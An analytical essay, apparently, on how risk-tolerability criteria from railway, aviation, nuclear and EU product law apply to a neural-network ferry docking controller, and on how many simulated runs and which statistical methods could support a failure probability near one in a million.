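European Union law now prescribes a common method for judging changes to the railway. *Is it safe enough?* (2014), a conference paper on the method, observes that the method applies to changes to an existing railway and so assumes that the present railway is safe. A company can justify a change by following established codes of practice, comparing it with a similar system, or estimating the risk explicitly.

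A learned controller usually can't use the easiest of these options, which is to follow existing standards. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) examines an automated train that must detect obstacles, sound its horn and brake. No standards existed for this function, so the developer had to either compare the train with a reference system, such as a human driver, or estimate the risk explicitly. A developer who chooses the estimate must show that the probability of an accident is below 10⁻⁷ if it kills one person and below 10⁻⁹ if it kills more. This requires data on timetables, braking, route geometry, obstacle frequency and the consequences of hitting obstacles. A docking controller would need similar data about the harbour.

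These figures come from what European law calls harmonised design targets, which are rates per hour of operation. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (2017) says they apply to technical systems, and Global Railway Review describes them as upper limits on the rate of purely technical failures. It is unclear whether a violation by a neural network counts as a purely technical failure. If the network steers the ferry into the quay in an unusual gust, every component may have worked and the software may have run as its developers built it. A developer would need the regulator to agree that such an event is a technical failure before comparing ε with a design target.

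Civil aviation has the best-known number of this kind. For large aeroplanes, European and American regulators require any catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, to be "extremely improbable". Their guidance puts this at less than one in a billion per flight hour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains the figure from history. Older aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. The regulators assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aeroplane has 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and shared the allowance among them:

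0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and it limits the risk to flights rather than to individual passengers. Someone who flies every week has a higher yearly risk than someone who flies once a year, even though the aircraft meets the same target for both.

Under an aviation-style rule, the operator would first have to classify a bad docking by its worst credible effect. If it could drown everyone aboard, the billion-to-one target would apply to the hourly rate of such dockings, and testing probably could not demonstrate so low a rate. The rule for large aeroplanes also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. So if one wrong command from the network could sink the ferry, even a very small ε would not be enough, and the operator would have to add an independent protection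 such as the device that cuts the thrust.

Experience in nuclear power suggests caution when a system only narrowly meets an absolute risk limit. Knochenhauer and colleagues report that calculated accident frequencies changed a great deal over the years, mostly upwards, as analysts widened the scope of their models and revised their data. The first estimate for a new kind of controller is probably incomplete too.

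### Dutch limits on places and groups

HSE's limits apply to the risk a person faces over a year, while the Dutch limits for hazardous industrial sites apply to the risk at a location. Lundteigen (2009), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria in the Landbased Process Industry*, notes that HSE issued guidelines, whereas the Dutch government set legally binding criteria. At the time, the yearly risk of death at a given location had to be below 1 in a million for vulnerable buildings, such as homes and hospitals, and below 1 in 100,000 for less vulnerable ones. Analysts draw these risks on a map as contours around the site. The Netherlands reorganised this area of law under its Environment and Planning Act in 2024, so these figures illustrate the approach but may not be the current limits.

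The Dutch also applied a stricter criterion to group risk. On an FN curve with logarithmic scales, the British criterion has a slope of −1, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The Dutch criterion has a slope of −2, so such an accident must be a hundred times rarer.

The choice of slope would matter a lot for the ferry. Suppose that violations kill the same number of people on average over many years, either one at a time or 50 at once. With a slope of −1, both patterns reach the same fraction of the frequency that the line allows. With a slope of −2, that fraction is 50 times larger when 50 people die at once. An operator could therefore satisfy a British-style criterion and fail a Dutch-style one with the same ε and the same expected number of deaths.

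Location limits protect neighbours, such as people in a café beside the terminal, so they would not cover the passengers. To use them, the analyst would have to know where the ferry ends up when a docking goes wrong and how fast it is moving there. The violation probability does not include this information, but a simulator could provide it if the developer recorded the details of each violation instead of only counting them.

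### ALARA and the American proposal to drop it

The International Commission on Radiological Protection introduced ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable". It closely resembles ALARP, but Haugen and Rausand explain that the usual difference is that ALARA has no level below which a risk is negligible. An operator subject to such a rule would have to show each time that no reasonable improvement remained, however small ε was.

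In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to stop requiring its licensees to follow ALARA, as it has for about 50 years. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reports that the NRC would keep its yearly dose limits of 5 rem for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public, but would no longer require companies to go below them where possible. Companies could also apply to let some workers receive 10 rem in a year, up to a total of 25 rem over five years. The proposal follows a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump called for an overhaul of nuclear regulation and singled out ALARA for criticism.

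Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Brumfiel that ALARA was a fair idea but in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures. She also objected that people disagree about what is reasonable. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has said that the rule no longer works. David Brenner of Columbia University explained that the small increase in cancer from a low dose is very hard to detect because about 40 per cent of Americans develop cancer at some point.

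Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wants to keep the rule. He concedes that it may be imperfect but credits it with reducing exposures to very low levels. He also points out that the NRC's own models imply some harm from low doses. The NRC has kept its model that treats every dose, however small, as adding a proportionate risk of cancer.

Lyman has the better of this exchange, because the American limits are weak without a duty of effort beneath them. Using the 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer per sievert that lies behind ONR's target, and 100 rem to the sievert, a worker who received the full limit would incur a risk of

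0.05 sieverts × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400, from each year's work.

That is two and a half times HSE's upper limit for workers. The corresponding figure for the public is 1 in 20,000. The 5 per cent figure may be too high for low doses, as Fingleton argues, but an agency that thought so would have reason to change its model too. Caffrey's complaint about ambiguity is fair, but more precise guidance on what is reasonable would address it without abolishing the duty.

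If the ferry's regulator dropped the duty of effort, passengers could lose a safeguard because the operator's estimate was wrong. Fingleton's presumption about broadly acceptable risks carries the same danger.

### "As far as possible" in European product law

European product law often sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. For many years, its rules on medical devices have required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". ISO 14971, an international standard for device makers, treated this phrase as similar to ALARP, which let manufacturers weigh the cost of a measure. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) recount in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that the European Commission objected in 2010, and the European version of the standard then excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk,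 and one consultancy advised clients who wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act reused the phrase "as far as possible" but left out the definition in the 2017 medical devices regulation, under which manufacturers need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that the phrase is unworkable without some such limit. Every developer has to stop reducing risk at some point, and a rule that forbids discussing cost encourages developers to choose that point arbitrarily and hide the reason. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits. Because such judgements depend on values, they also wanted regulators and the people affected to take part.

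Their argument makes ALARP, with its bias towards safety, look like a sensible middle way. Their evidence is weaker, because it consists largely of complaints from the industry and its advisers, who would benefit from a looser rule. This evidence shows that the strict wording caused confusion, but not that it made devices less safe.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, settles only part of the dispute. Article 9(5) requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage each hazard so that the remaining risk, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not define "acceptable". The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible". That phrase does not mention cost, but Article 9(3) limits the whole process to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or information. Article 9(8) requires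 tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A bound on the violation probability could meet such a threshold, but the Act does not set one, so someone else must choose it.

The lawmakers expected technical standards to fill in the detail. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, object that neither the Act nor the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, explains why meeting its requirements would make a product safe. They also found that a safety component counts as high-risk under the Act only if it needs an outside assessment, and that some machinery components need one only where no harmonised standard exists. A person-detection system could therefore stop counting as high-risk when a committee publishes a standard,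 without becoming any safer.

The duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own European safety law. Marine equipment is among these products, but the Act leaves its regulation mainly to its own directive, so Article 9 would apply to a docking controller only indirectly.

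If a rule requires only effort, a developer can satisfy it and still leave too much risk. van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Acceptable Misalignment* about robots that keep learning in use. They argue that the risk left after every available measure has been taken is acceptable only if it is also limited and justified, and if the assessment stays open to revision. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) raises a similar objection to ALARP. When a technology is immature, all the practicable measures together may still leave more risk than the people affected would accept, so ALARP can be too lax. It can also be too strict, because it demands further reductions in a risk that is already reasonable. HSE's upper limit only partly corrects the laxity, since a risk can be well below that limit and still be more than passengers would accept from an experimental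 controller.

### Where a probability bound fits

| Kind of rule | Rule | Standard | Use of a bound (ε, β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute number | MEM | 1 in 100,000 a year per person, for a whole technical system | Usable after conversion to a person's yearly risk of death |
| Absolute number | European railway design targets | 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹ per hour, depending on severity | Usable after conversion to an hourly rate, if a violation counts as a technical failure |
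| Absolute number | Aviation target | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | Usable in principle, but cannot meet the ban on catastrophe from a single failure |
| Absolute number | Dutch limits (2009) | 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000 a year at a location; a line of slope −2 for groups | Needs the place and severity of each violation as well |
| Comparison | GAMAB, positive risk balance | The existing system or a human operator | Usable only alongside the comparator's rate and severity in the same conditions |
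| Effort | ALARA | No reasonable reduction left | Helps to compare design options; needs a record of the options and reasons for rejecting them |
| Effort and judgement | AI Act, Article 9 | Reduction as far as technically feasible, and a residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | Can meet a test threshold; needs someone to set the threshold and justify the judgement |

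## From a yearly risk limit to a required failure probability

HSE's limits apply to one person over a year, while the developer's bound applies to one docking. To compare them, the operator multiplies three numbers:

yearly individual risk = dockings with the person aboard × chance of a violation per docking × chance that a violation kills that person.

For the ferry's commuter, with ε as the chance of a violation, this gives

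500 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.02 = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

That is a tenth of the public limit of 1 in 10,000. Adding up 500 small risks slightly overstates the total, because a person can die only once, but the difference is negligible here. The sum is still an upper bound if bad dockings cluster, for example in a stormy week.

An error in any of the three numbers makes the calculated risk wrong by the same factor. If a study of collisions showed that the chance of death was 0.1 instead of 0.02, the commuter's calculated risk would rise to half the public limit, even though the developer's statistics had not changed.

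ε is an average over all dockings, and the commuter's dockings are not a representative sample of them. Suppose that every violation happened during the 1,000 busiest dockings of the year, when other vessels crowd the harbour, and that all 500 of the commuter's dockings were among them. An average of 10⁻⁶ over 10,000 dockings would then mean a violation probability of 10⁻⁵ for each busy docking, and the commuter's risk would be 1 in 10,000, which is the limit. The operator should therefore ask for a separate bound for the times when the most exposed passengers travel.

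The crew need their own calculation. A deckhand who worked 2,500 dockings a year would face five times the commuter's risk, but the deckhand's limit is ten times higher. The broadly acceptable level is the same for both, so an operator aiming for it has to meet the stricter failure probability calculated for the deckhand.

### Leaving room for other hazards

The same equation gives the ε that a target requires. The commuter's exposure and chance of death have a product of 10, so ε must be a tenth of the target. Meeting the public limit requires an ε of 10⁻⁵, and meeting the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million requires 10⁻⁷.

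These values leave nothing for the ferry's other hazards, which count towards the same limits, so the operator has to divide each limit among all the hazards, which engineers call apportionment. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, say that British chemical sites usually allow any one accident scenario a tenth of the limit, because a site may have about ten comparable scenarios. They concede that this is a very generic rule of thumb.

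A tenth of the public limit is 1 in 100,000 a year, so the docking network would use up its entire share. Meeting a tenth of the broadly acceptable level would require an ε of 10⁻⁸. Stanley and colleagues divide the broadly acceptable level when they set targets for groups, but not for individual risk. However, ten hazards at 1 in a million each add up to ten times that level, so an operator who wants to claim that the whole service's risk is broadly acceptable should divide it for individual risk too.

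The ferry's operator does not have to use a tenth. If records show that docking accounts for most of the danger on a short, sheltered crossing, docking can have a larger share, as long as all the shares add up to no more than the limit.

The target within the tolerable region is also a choice. Stanley and colleagues suggest that existing sites aim for the middle of the region, and new sites or projects for the broadly acceptable line. A newly trained docking network looks more like a new project, so an ε of 10⁻⁷ or below seems appropriate.

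Other safeguards can relax this requirement. In layer of protection analysis, which Stanley and colleagues discuss, engineers multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. If the device that cuts the thrust failed once in every 100 times it was needed, the network could make 100 times as many dangerous approaches for the same number of collisions. This calculation holds only if the device and the network fail independently. If both relied on the same speed sensor, one fault could make both fail.

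### Accidents that kill many people

Societal risk depends on every docking, whoever is aboard. With 10,000 dockings a year and an ε of 10⁻⁶, the ferry has an average of 0.01 violations a year, or one per century. Each violation exposes 50 people to a 0.02 chance of dying, so it kills one person on average. The expected number of deaths is therefore 0.01 a year.

If all these deaths came from total losses that killed 50 people at once, such losses would happen

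0.01 ÷ 50 = 0.0002 times a year, or once in 5,000 years.

That is exactly HSE's criterion for an accident with 50 or more deaths. The same ε that puts the commuter's risk well below the individual limit leaves no margin for societal risk, because the commuter is aboard for only one docking in 20, while the societal figure counts all 20.

The ferry does no better if each violation instead kills one person. Stanley and colleagues explain that HSE guidance of 2012 extended the single criterion into a line with a slope of −1, which passes through 0.01 accidents a year at one death, so the ferry would again be on the line. HSE calls the region above this line "uncomfortably high" instead of "intolerable". Stanley and colleagues suspect that HSE softened the term because its policy is not to enforce reductions in societal risk at that level. HSE's broadly acceptable line is 100 times lower and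 would require an ε of 10⁻⁸.

Stanley and colleagues propose an even lower target of one expected death in 100,000 years for a single scenario at a new chemical site. The ferry would need an ε of 10⁻⁹ to meet it. They devised the target for simple analyses of accidents with up to ten deaths, so it is only a rough guide for a vessel that carries 50 people.

They also warn that people often confuse the two kinds of risk. An operator who compared the 0.01 deaths a year with the individual limit of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly conclude that the ferry was 100 times too dangerous. Dividing the 0.01 deaths among all the ferry's passengers would instead understate the commuter's risk. If 5,000 different people used the ferry, the average risk would be 2 in a million a year, a fifth of the commuter's.

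| Target | Yearly level | ε that the ferry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public limit, all of it for docking | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Public limit, a tenth for docking | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| HSE's criterion for 50 deaths, if every fatal accident is a total loss | 1 in 5,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Broadly acceptable individual risk, all of it for docking | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Broadly acceptable individual risk, a tenth for docking | 1 in 10,000,000 | 10⁻⁸ |
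| Broadly acceptable line for 50 deaths, if every fatal accident is a total loss | 1 in 500,000 | 10⁻⁸ |

### How many runs the bound takes

The simplest way to support a small ε is to simulate many dockings and find no violations. If the true chance of a violation were ε, the chance of N independent runs without one would be (1 − ε)ᴺ. The developer chooses N so that this chance is no greater than β:

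N = ln β ÷ ln(1 − ε), which is close to ln(1/β) ÷ ε.

For an ε of 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.001, N is about 6.9 million. The ferry would need 690 years to make that many real dockings. A year without a violation supports an ε of only about 7 × 10⁻⁴, which would put the commuter's risk at roughly 1 in 145 a year.

The evidence therefore has to come mostly from simulation, where this many runs is more practical. If simulating one docking in detail took a minute of processor time, 6.9 million runs would take 13 years on one processor, or five days on 1,000. An ε of 10⁻⁸ would require 690 million runs, which would take about 16 months on the same 1,000 processors. Lowering β from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ would only triple the number of runs.

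The formula requires the runs to be independent draws from the distribution the claim is about and the network to be fixed before the test, so the developer cannot reuse the runs that trained it. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) call this the holdout method, because the developer holds back some data only for testing. They argue that it is usually the best choice when new simulations are easy to run.

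The holdout method also works when the sample contains violations. The analyst then uses the binomial distribution to calculate the probability of seeing at most that many violations, rather than the probability of seeing none. One violation in the ferry's 6.9 million runs would raise the bound from 10⁻⁶ to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

After a violation, however, a developer will usually want to correct the fault and retrain the network. The retrained network needs a new sample, because the old runs tested a different controller. If the developer tests ten versions this way and reports the first clean sample, the chance that the bound is wrong can be as high as 1 in 100, not the stated 1 in 1,000. The regulator should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested.

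The confidence 1 − β describes the sampling procedure, while 1 − ε describes the share of dockings that stay safe, so one cannot be substituted for the other. A failure probability per docking also has to be converted before it can be compared with an hourly or yearly limit. If each docking takes ten minutes, 10⁻⁶ per docking is 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour of docking. Over the ferry's 10,000 dockings a year, it is 1 per cent a year.

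### Using samples to build a certificate

Counting violations shows how often the ferry gets into trouble, but the developer may also want a map of where it goes, or of the states in which the network can safely have control. Scenario optimisation produces such a result and its guarantee from the same sample. The developer might look for the smallest region that contains every sampled run, for instance. In the version that Smith and colleagues use, a sufficient number of samples is

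N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d),

where d is the number of quantities that the developer adjusts to fit the sample. The more of these there are, the more easily the result can fit the sample without fitting future runs. The formula assumes independent samples and a convex problem, which roughly means one without separate local optima in which a search could get stuck.

The ferry would need about 16 million runs for an ε of 10⁻⁶ with one adjustable quantity, and about 214 million with 100. A developer could not treat all the parameters of a large neural network as adjustable quantities, because there are too many and the problem would no longer be convex.

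Smith and colleagues avoid this by estimating a single quantity for each time step. They draw pairs of nearby starting states, run both members of each pair with the same commands, and record the largest distance between paired runs. They certify a starting state only if its run would stay safe with that distance as a margin. Their drone race has 12 state variables, and they used 158 pairs, which gives an ε of 0.1 at a β of 0.001. They chose such a large ε because the drone also has to certify new regions during flight, with a tenth of a second for each control step.

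For non-convex problems, developers can use a related method called wait-and-judge, which removes sampled runs one at a time and counts how many change the answer. Dietrich and colleagues compared it with the holdout method on a model of a quadrotor with six state variables and no learned controller, using 3,000 runs and a β of 10⁻⁹ for each method. Wait-and-judge took five and a half hours and gave an ε of 0.051. The holdout method took less than a minute and gave 0.019, using 1,000 runs to build the estimated set and 2,000 to test it. With only ten test runs, its ε rose to 0.874, which is too high to be useful.

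*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids holding data back for testing. It trains a controller on a few runs, adds the remaining run on which the controller does worst to the training data, and repeats until the controller handles all the remaining runs. The resulting bound on the failure probability is tighter when training uses fewer runs, but it can never be lower than the share of the data used for training. If training used ten runs, an ε of 10⁻⁶ would therefore take more than ten million runs in total. The method is most useful where data are expensive, as with real dockings, and offers little advantage to a developer who can simulate millions of new ones.

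At such low probabilities, the choice of statistical method can greatly change the number of runs needed. Paccagnan and colleagues also describe PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover a random choice among many controllers. In their classical form, these bounds shrink only with the square root of the number of runs, so reaching 10⁻⁶ would take about 11 trillion runs even with no violations and the most favourable assumptions. Other versions are tighter, but a regulator should not assume that a bound is practical at this level just because it has been proved.

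### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction scores each run by how badly it went. If a new run is exchangeable with 1,000 earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,001, so the chance that it is worse than all the others is at most 1 in 1,001. This bound assumes only exchangeability, so it holds whatever the distribution of scores.

In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) applied this to a neural network that steers a simulated car around three obstacles. The score was the total distance by which a run strayed outside a series of safe boxes or missed its target. They trained a network for each of three starting points and simulated 1,000 runs with each network. Every run scored zero, so they concluded that a future run would be safe "at 99.9% confidence". That figure is 1 − ε in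 the terms used for the ferry, so ε is 0.001.

The probability of 0.001 in this guarantee is an average over all the samples the developers might have drawn, including unlucky ones, and there is no separate β. For 99.9 per cent confidence in the bound from this particular sample, the same 1,000 clean runs support an ε no lower than about 0.007. Conformal prediction would likewise reach 10⁻⁶ with about a million clean dockings instead of 6.9 million, but it would give the operator a weaker guarantee. Paccagnan and colleagues describe a version with a separate confidence parameter, which gives the same answer as the formula for N when the sample is clean.

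Xu and colleagues also enlarged the region of starting states for one of the networks by 10, 20 and 30 per cent. None of the 1,000 runs at each size produced a violation, so they obtained the same certificate each time. A wider region is presumably harder for the network, but 1,000 runs are too few to detect an increase from, say, one violation in a million runs to one in 20,000.

### Barrier certificates

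A stochastic barrier certificate bounds the probability of failure without sampling runs. The developer looks for a function that assigns a non-negative number to every state. That number must be at most 1 in every possible starting state, be at least some large number B in every unsafe state, and fall in expectation as the system moves. The chance of reaching an unsafe state before the goal is then at most 1/B. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1 in an unfavourable game has at most a 1 in B chance of ever holding £B.

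Kong and colleagues required a success probability of 0.95 in their tests with a hard guarantee, which corresponds to a B of 20. The most realistic test used a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft changing from near-hover to forward flight. Training the neural controller and its certificate together took 23 hours and divided a space of only three state variables into about 167,000 cells. The certificate for their five-variable test system took 32 hours.

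The controlled systems succeeded in every ordinary simulation that Kong and colleagues ran, so the true failure rate may be far below the guaranteed 0.05. For the ferry, B would have to be a million, and the developer would have to find a function that rises that steeply between the harbour entrance and the quay while still falling on average along every approach. The guarantee also assumes that the equations of motion are right and that disturbances behave like the random noise in the model, but real gusts may behave differently.

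With a million sampled states and a β of 10⁻⁹, their sampled version certified a ten-variable test system at a success probability of 0.999994, or six failures in a million runs. This appears closer to the ferry's requirement, but it holds only if the certificate's conditions are also met in the part of the state space where the sample did not establish that they hold, which is up to about 0.013 per cent of it. This limit, ε, is a share of states, not of runs. The last few metres in front of the quay are a tiny share of the ferry's possible positions, but the ferry passes through them on every docking.

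### The published figures beside the ferry's

| Work | System | Samples | ε | What ε limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Drone race, 12 state variables, learned controller | 158 | 0.1 | Unsafe starting states that the certificate wrongly passes |
| Dietrich and colleagues | Quadrotor, 6 state variables, no learned controller | 3,000 | 0.019 | Runs that end outside the estimated set |
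| Xu and colleagues | Car, 3 state variables, neural controller | 1,000 | 0.001 | Runs that fail the safety check |
| Kong and colleagues, hard guarantee | Tilt-rotor, 3 state variables, neural controller | None | 0.05 | Runs that fail to reach the goal safely |
| Kong and colleagues, sampled | Test system, 10 state variables | 1,000,000 | 0.00013 | States where the certificate's conditions may fail |
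| Invented ferry | Docking, neural controller | 6.9 million | 0.000001 | Dockings that enter an unsafe state |

The lowest ε in the table for whole runs of a learned controller is 0.001. If the ferry's network had that violation probability, the commuter's risk would be 1 in 100 a year, 100 times the public limit. A developer cannot cite these papers as precedents for a claim of 10⁻⁶.

They don't show that supporting such a claim is infeasible either. They were meant to demonstrate methods, and mostly used samples small enough to process in seconds or minutes. Xu and colleagues needed about 0.025 seconds to simulate a run, so 6.9 million runs would have taken about two days on their computer. A realistic model of a ferry, with waves, currents and sensor faults, would require the same number of runs, but each would take much longer.

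### Why the number of runs does not depend on the system's complexity

A ferry model with 12 state variables needs no more runs than one with two, because the bound concerns a single yes-or-no question about each run. Locating the edge of the reachable set is much harder, and Liu and colleagues proved that it takes exponential effort in the worst case.

By their formula, the number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. Suppose an analyst wants to locate the reachable set to within a tenth of the radius of the starting set, with 99.9 per cent confidence, for a system in which two nearby runs can move apart by a factor of up to 2.7. Some such systems with six state variables need at least about 20 million samples, and some with 12 need at least about 120 trillion.

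These are worst cases, and a particular ferry may be easier. But Liu and colleagues also found the effect in simulations of a robot arm. Based on the trend in their results, halving the error took about 12 times as many samples with four state variables and about 65 times as many with eight. Choosing starting states to find the edges of the set reduced these factors to about 7 and 23.

Dietrich and colleagues similarly conclude that turning a sampled estimate into a certainty by enlarging the estimated set takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. It also requires extra assumptions about how fast runs can diverge. An operator with 6.9 million clean dockings can therefore calculate a yearly risk, but should not tell the regulator that the ferry cannot hit the quay.

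### Rare-event simulation

A sample without violations also gives the operator no accidents to study. The operator needs to know how fast the ferry would hit the quay and how many people would die, and millions of uneventful dockings provide no data on either. Rare-event simulation makes violations more frequent in the simulator, then corrects the probability estimate for the increase.

One form is importance sampling. Suppose a certain kind of severe gust occurs in one docking in 10,000. The developer makes it occur in half of the simulated dockings, which is 5,000 times too often, so each violation in such a gust counts as only 1/5,000 of a violation. If 50 out of 10,000 simulated dockings end in a violation, all of them in the gust, the estimate is

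50 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁶ per docking.

Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million runs to produce as many violations.

Another form, called splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. The developer first estimates how often the ferry approaches the quay a little too fast, then starts many new runs from those states to see how often the excess speed grows, and repeats this in stages until the ferry hits the quay. If there are six stages and one run in ten passes each stage, the overall probability is 10⁻⁶, and a few thousand runs may be enough for a rough estimate.

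Both forms estimate the violation probability itself, whereas a sample with no violations gives only an upper bound. Comparing the risk with the tolerability limits requires a best estimate, which the operator can take from either form. The simulated violations also provide impact speeds and angles for the study behind the 0.02 chance of death.

Both methods also depend on the developer's idea of how the ferry fails. Suppose the network had an unsuspected fault that caused a violation in one of every 100,000 dockings in calm weather. The importance sampling example includes only about 5,000 dockings without the gust, so it would have a 95 per cent chance of missing the fault. The developer would report 10⁻⁶ when the true figure was 11 times that. Splitting can fail in the same way if the network goes from a normal approach to a disastrous command without passing through the intermediate stages.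 The fault would cause about 69 violations in 6.9 million ordinary runs, so a developer who uses rare-event simulation should do the ordinary runs as well.

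## Whether the probability holds in real operation

The tolerability limits apply to deaths in real accidents, while the developer's ε of 10⁻⁶ applies to simulated dockings. If the simulator models the ferry or the harbour inaccurately, ε may be wrong, and running more simulations will not correct it.

### What the claim assumes

The claim assumes that the equations of motion describe the real ferry. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, observe that controllers trained only in simulation are often unsafe or unreliable on physical machines. If engineers tuned the simulator in open water, for instance, it may mispredict how the hull responds in the shallows beside the quay.

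The simulator must also reproduce the sensors' errors, which are hard to check without an independent measurement of the ferry's true state. *Robustness without Wrinkles* (2026), a paper on a rope-handling robot, deals with this by calibrating one combined error, the difference between the model's prediction of the next observation and what the cameras return. The resulting guarantee covers the perceived state, and extends to the true state only with an added margin for perception errors. If the ferry's position sensor always placed it half a metre too far from the quay, successive readings would agree and the combined error would look small.

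The probability holds in real operation only if the simulated gusts, currents, traffic and starting speeds occur about as often as the real ones. Real dockings must also be reasonably independent of each other, but they share one hull, one set of sensors and one season's weather. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a mass stranding of robotaxis attributed to a concert crowd overloading the mobile phone network. Shared causes like this make a clean record less reassuring, even if the average rate of violations is right.

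Finally, the controller and its surroundings must stay the same. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, note that a guarantee based on sampled runs applies to the distribution that produced them, which depends on the starting states and the controller in use. Records of crew dockings therefore describe the situations that a crew gets into. A controller built for performance often uses its thrusters at their limits, which takes the system into more extreme states. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) likewise finds that replacing the controller that collected the data with a neural network shifts the states that the system visits. Other people may also adapt. If skippers learned that the automated ferry always gives way, they might start to cut across its path.

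### Two corrections for a mismatch

The simplest correction uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Call this difference d for real and simulated runs. A violation is one such event, so

real violation probability ≤ ε + d.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a version of this rule for conformal guarantees in an unrelated application. For the ferry, a d of 0.001 gives the commuter a bound of

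500 × (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³) × 0.02 ≈ 10⁻², or 1 in 100 a year.

That is 1,000 times the original figure and 100 times the public limit. Even if the whole public limit were allotted to docking, d could be at most 9 × 10⁻⁶. The developer cannot make up for a larger d by reducing ε, because the bound would still be d if ε were zero. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) applies this correction to reachability analysis and finds that it gives no guarantee unless the target failure probability is larger than the shift.

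The other correction uses a ratio. If no kind of run is more than ρ times as likely in reality as in the simulator, then

real violation probability ≤ ρ × ε.

If ρ is 10, the ferry's bound rises to 10⁻⁵ per docking and the commuter's risk rises to 1 in 10,000 a year, equal to the public limit. If every fatal accident were a total loss, such losses could happen once in 500 years, ten times as often as the criterion for accidents with 50 deaths allows.

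The ratio gives a tighter bound when ε is small, but it requires the simulator to produce every kind of run that can happen in reality. If logs sometimes drift into the real harbour but never into the simulated one, no finite ρ exists. The operator can then calculate ρ for only the conditions that the simulator covers and add the real probability of meeting any others to the bound. If logs were present in one docking out of 100,000, they would add 10⁻⁵.

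Small mismatches also build up over a run. Suppose the simulator draws a new gust every second for ten minutes, and that real gusts of any given strength are at most 1 per cent more likely than simulated ones. A particular sequence of gusts could then be up to 1.01⁶⁰⁰, or about 390, times as likely in real operation as in the simulator.

Choosing a distribution for convenience can make ρ even larger. If the developer drew starting states uniformly from a box with 12 state variables, and real dockings used only half the range of each variable, ρ would be at least 2¹², or 4,096.

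### Measuring the mismatch

Both corrections need a number that they don't provide. Hashemi and colleagues let the user specify the size of the shift. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), which studies the use of parked electric cars to store energy, acknowledges that provable guarantees are extremely difficult to obtain without some known connection between the two distributions.

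The operator would need a very large number of real dockings to show, by comparison with simulated ones, that d is small. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) proves that no method can reliably detect a violation rate of ν with far fewer than 1/ν samples. The same limit applies to d, because the real harbour might match the simulator except in a share d of dockings, all of which end in violations. Ruling out a d of 9 × 10⁻⁶ with 99.9 per cent confidence would take about 770,000 real dockings without a violation, or 77 years of service. With that many, the operator could bound the real violation probability directly, without the simulator.

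The total variation between whole runs, d, is also pessimistic because it includes differences that don't affect safety. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 real trials of a mobile robot in a laboratory arranged like the simulation. The safety rate was 99.1 per cent in simulation and 99.2 per cent in reality, but the share of successful runs fell from 98.3 to 90.0 per cent. Since d is at least as large as the difference for any single event, it must have been about 0.08 or more. The first correction would therefore have allowed a violation rate of about 9 per cent, although the observed rate was 0.8 per cent.

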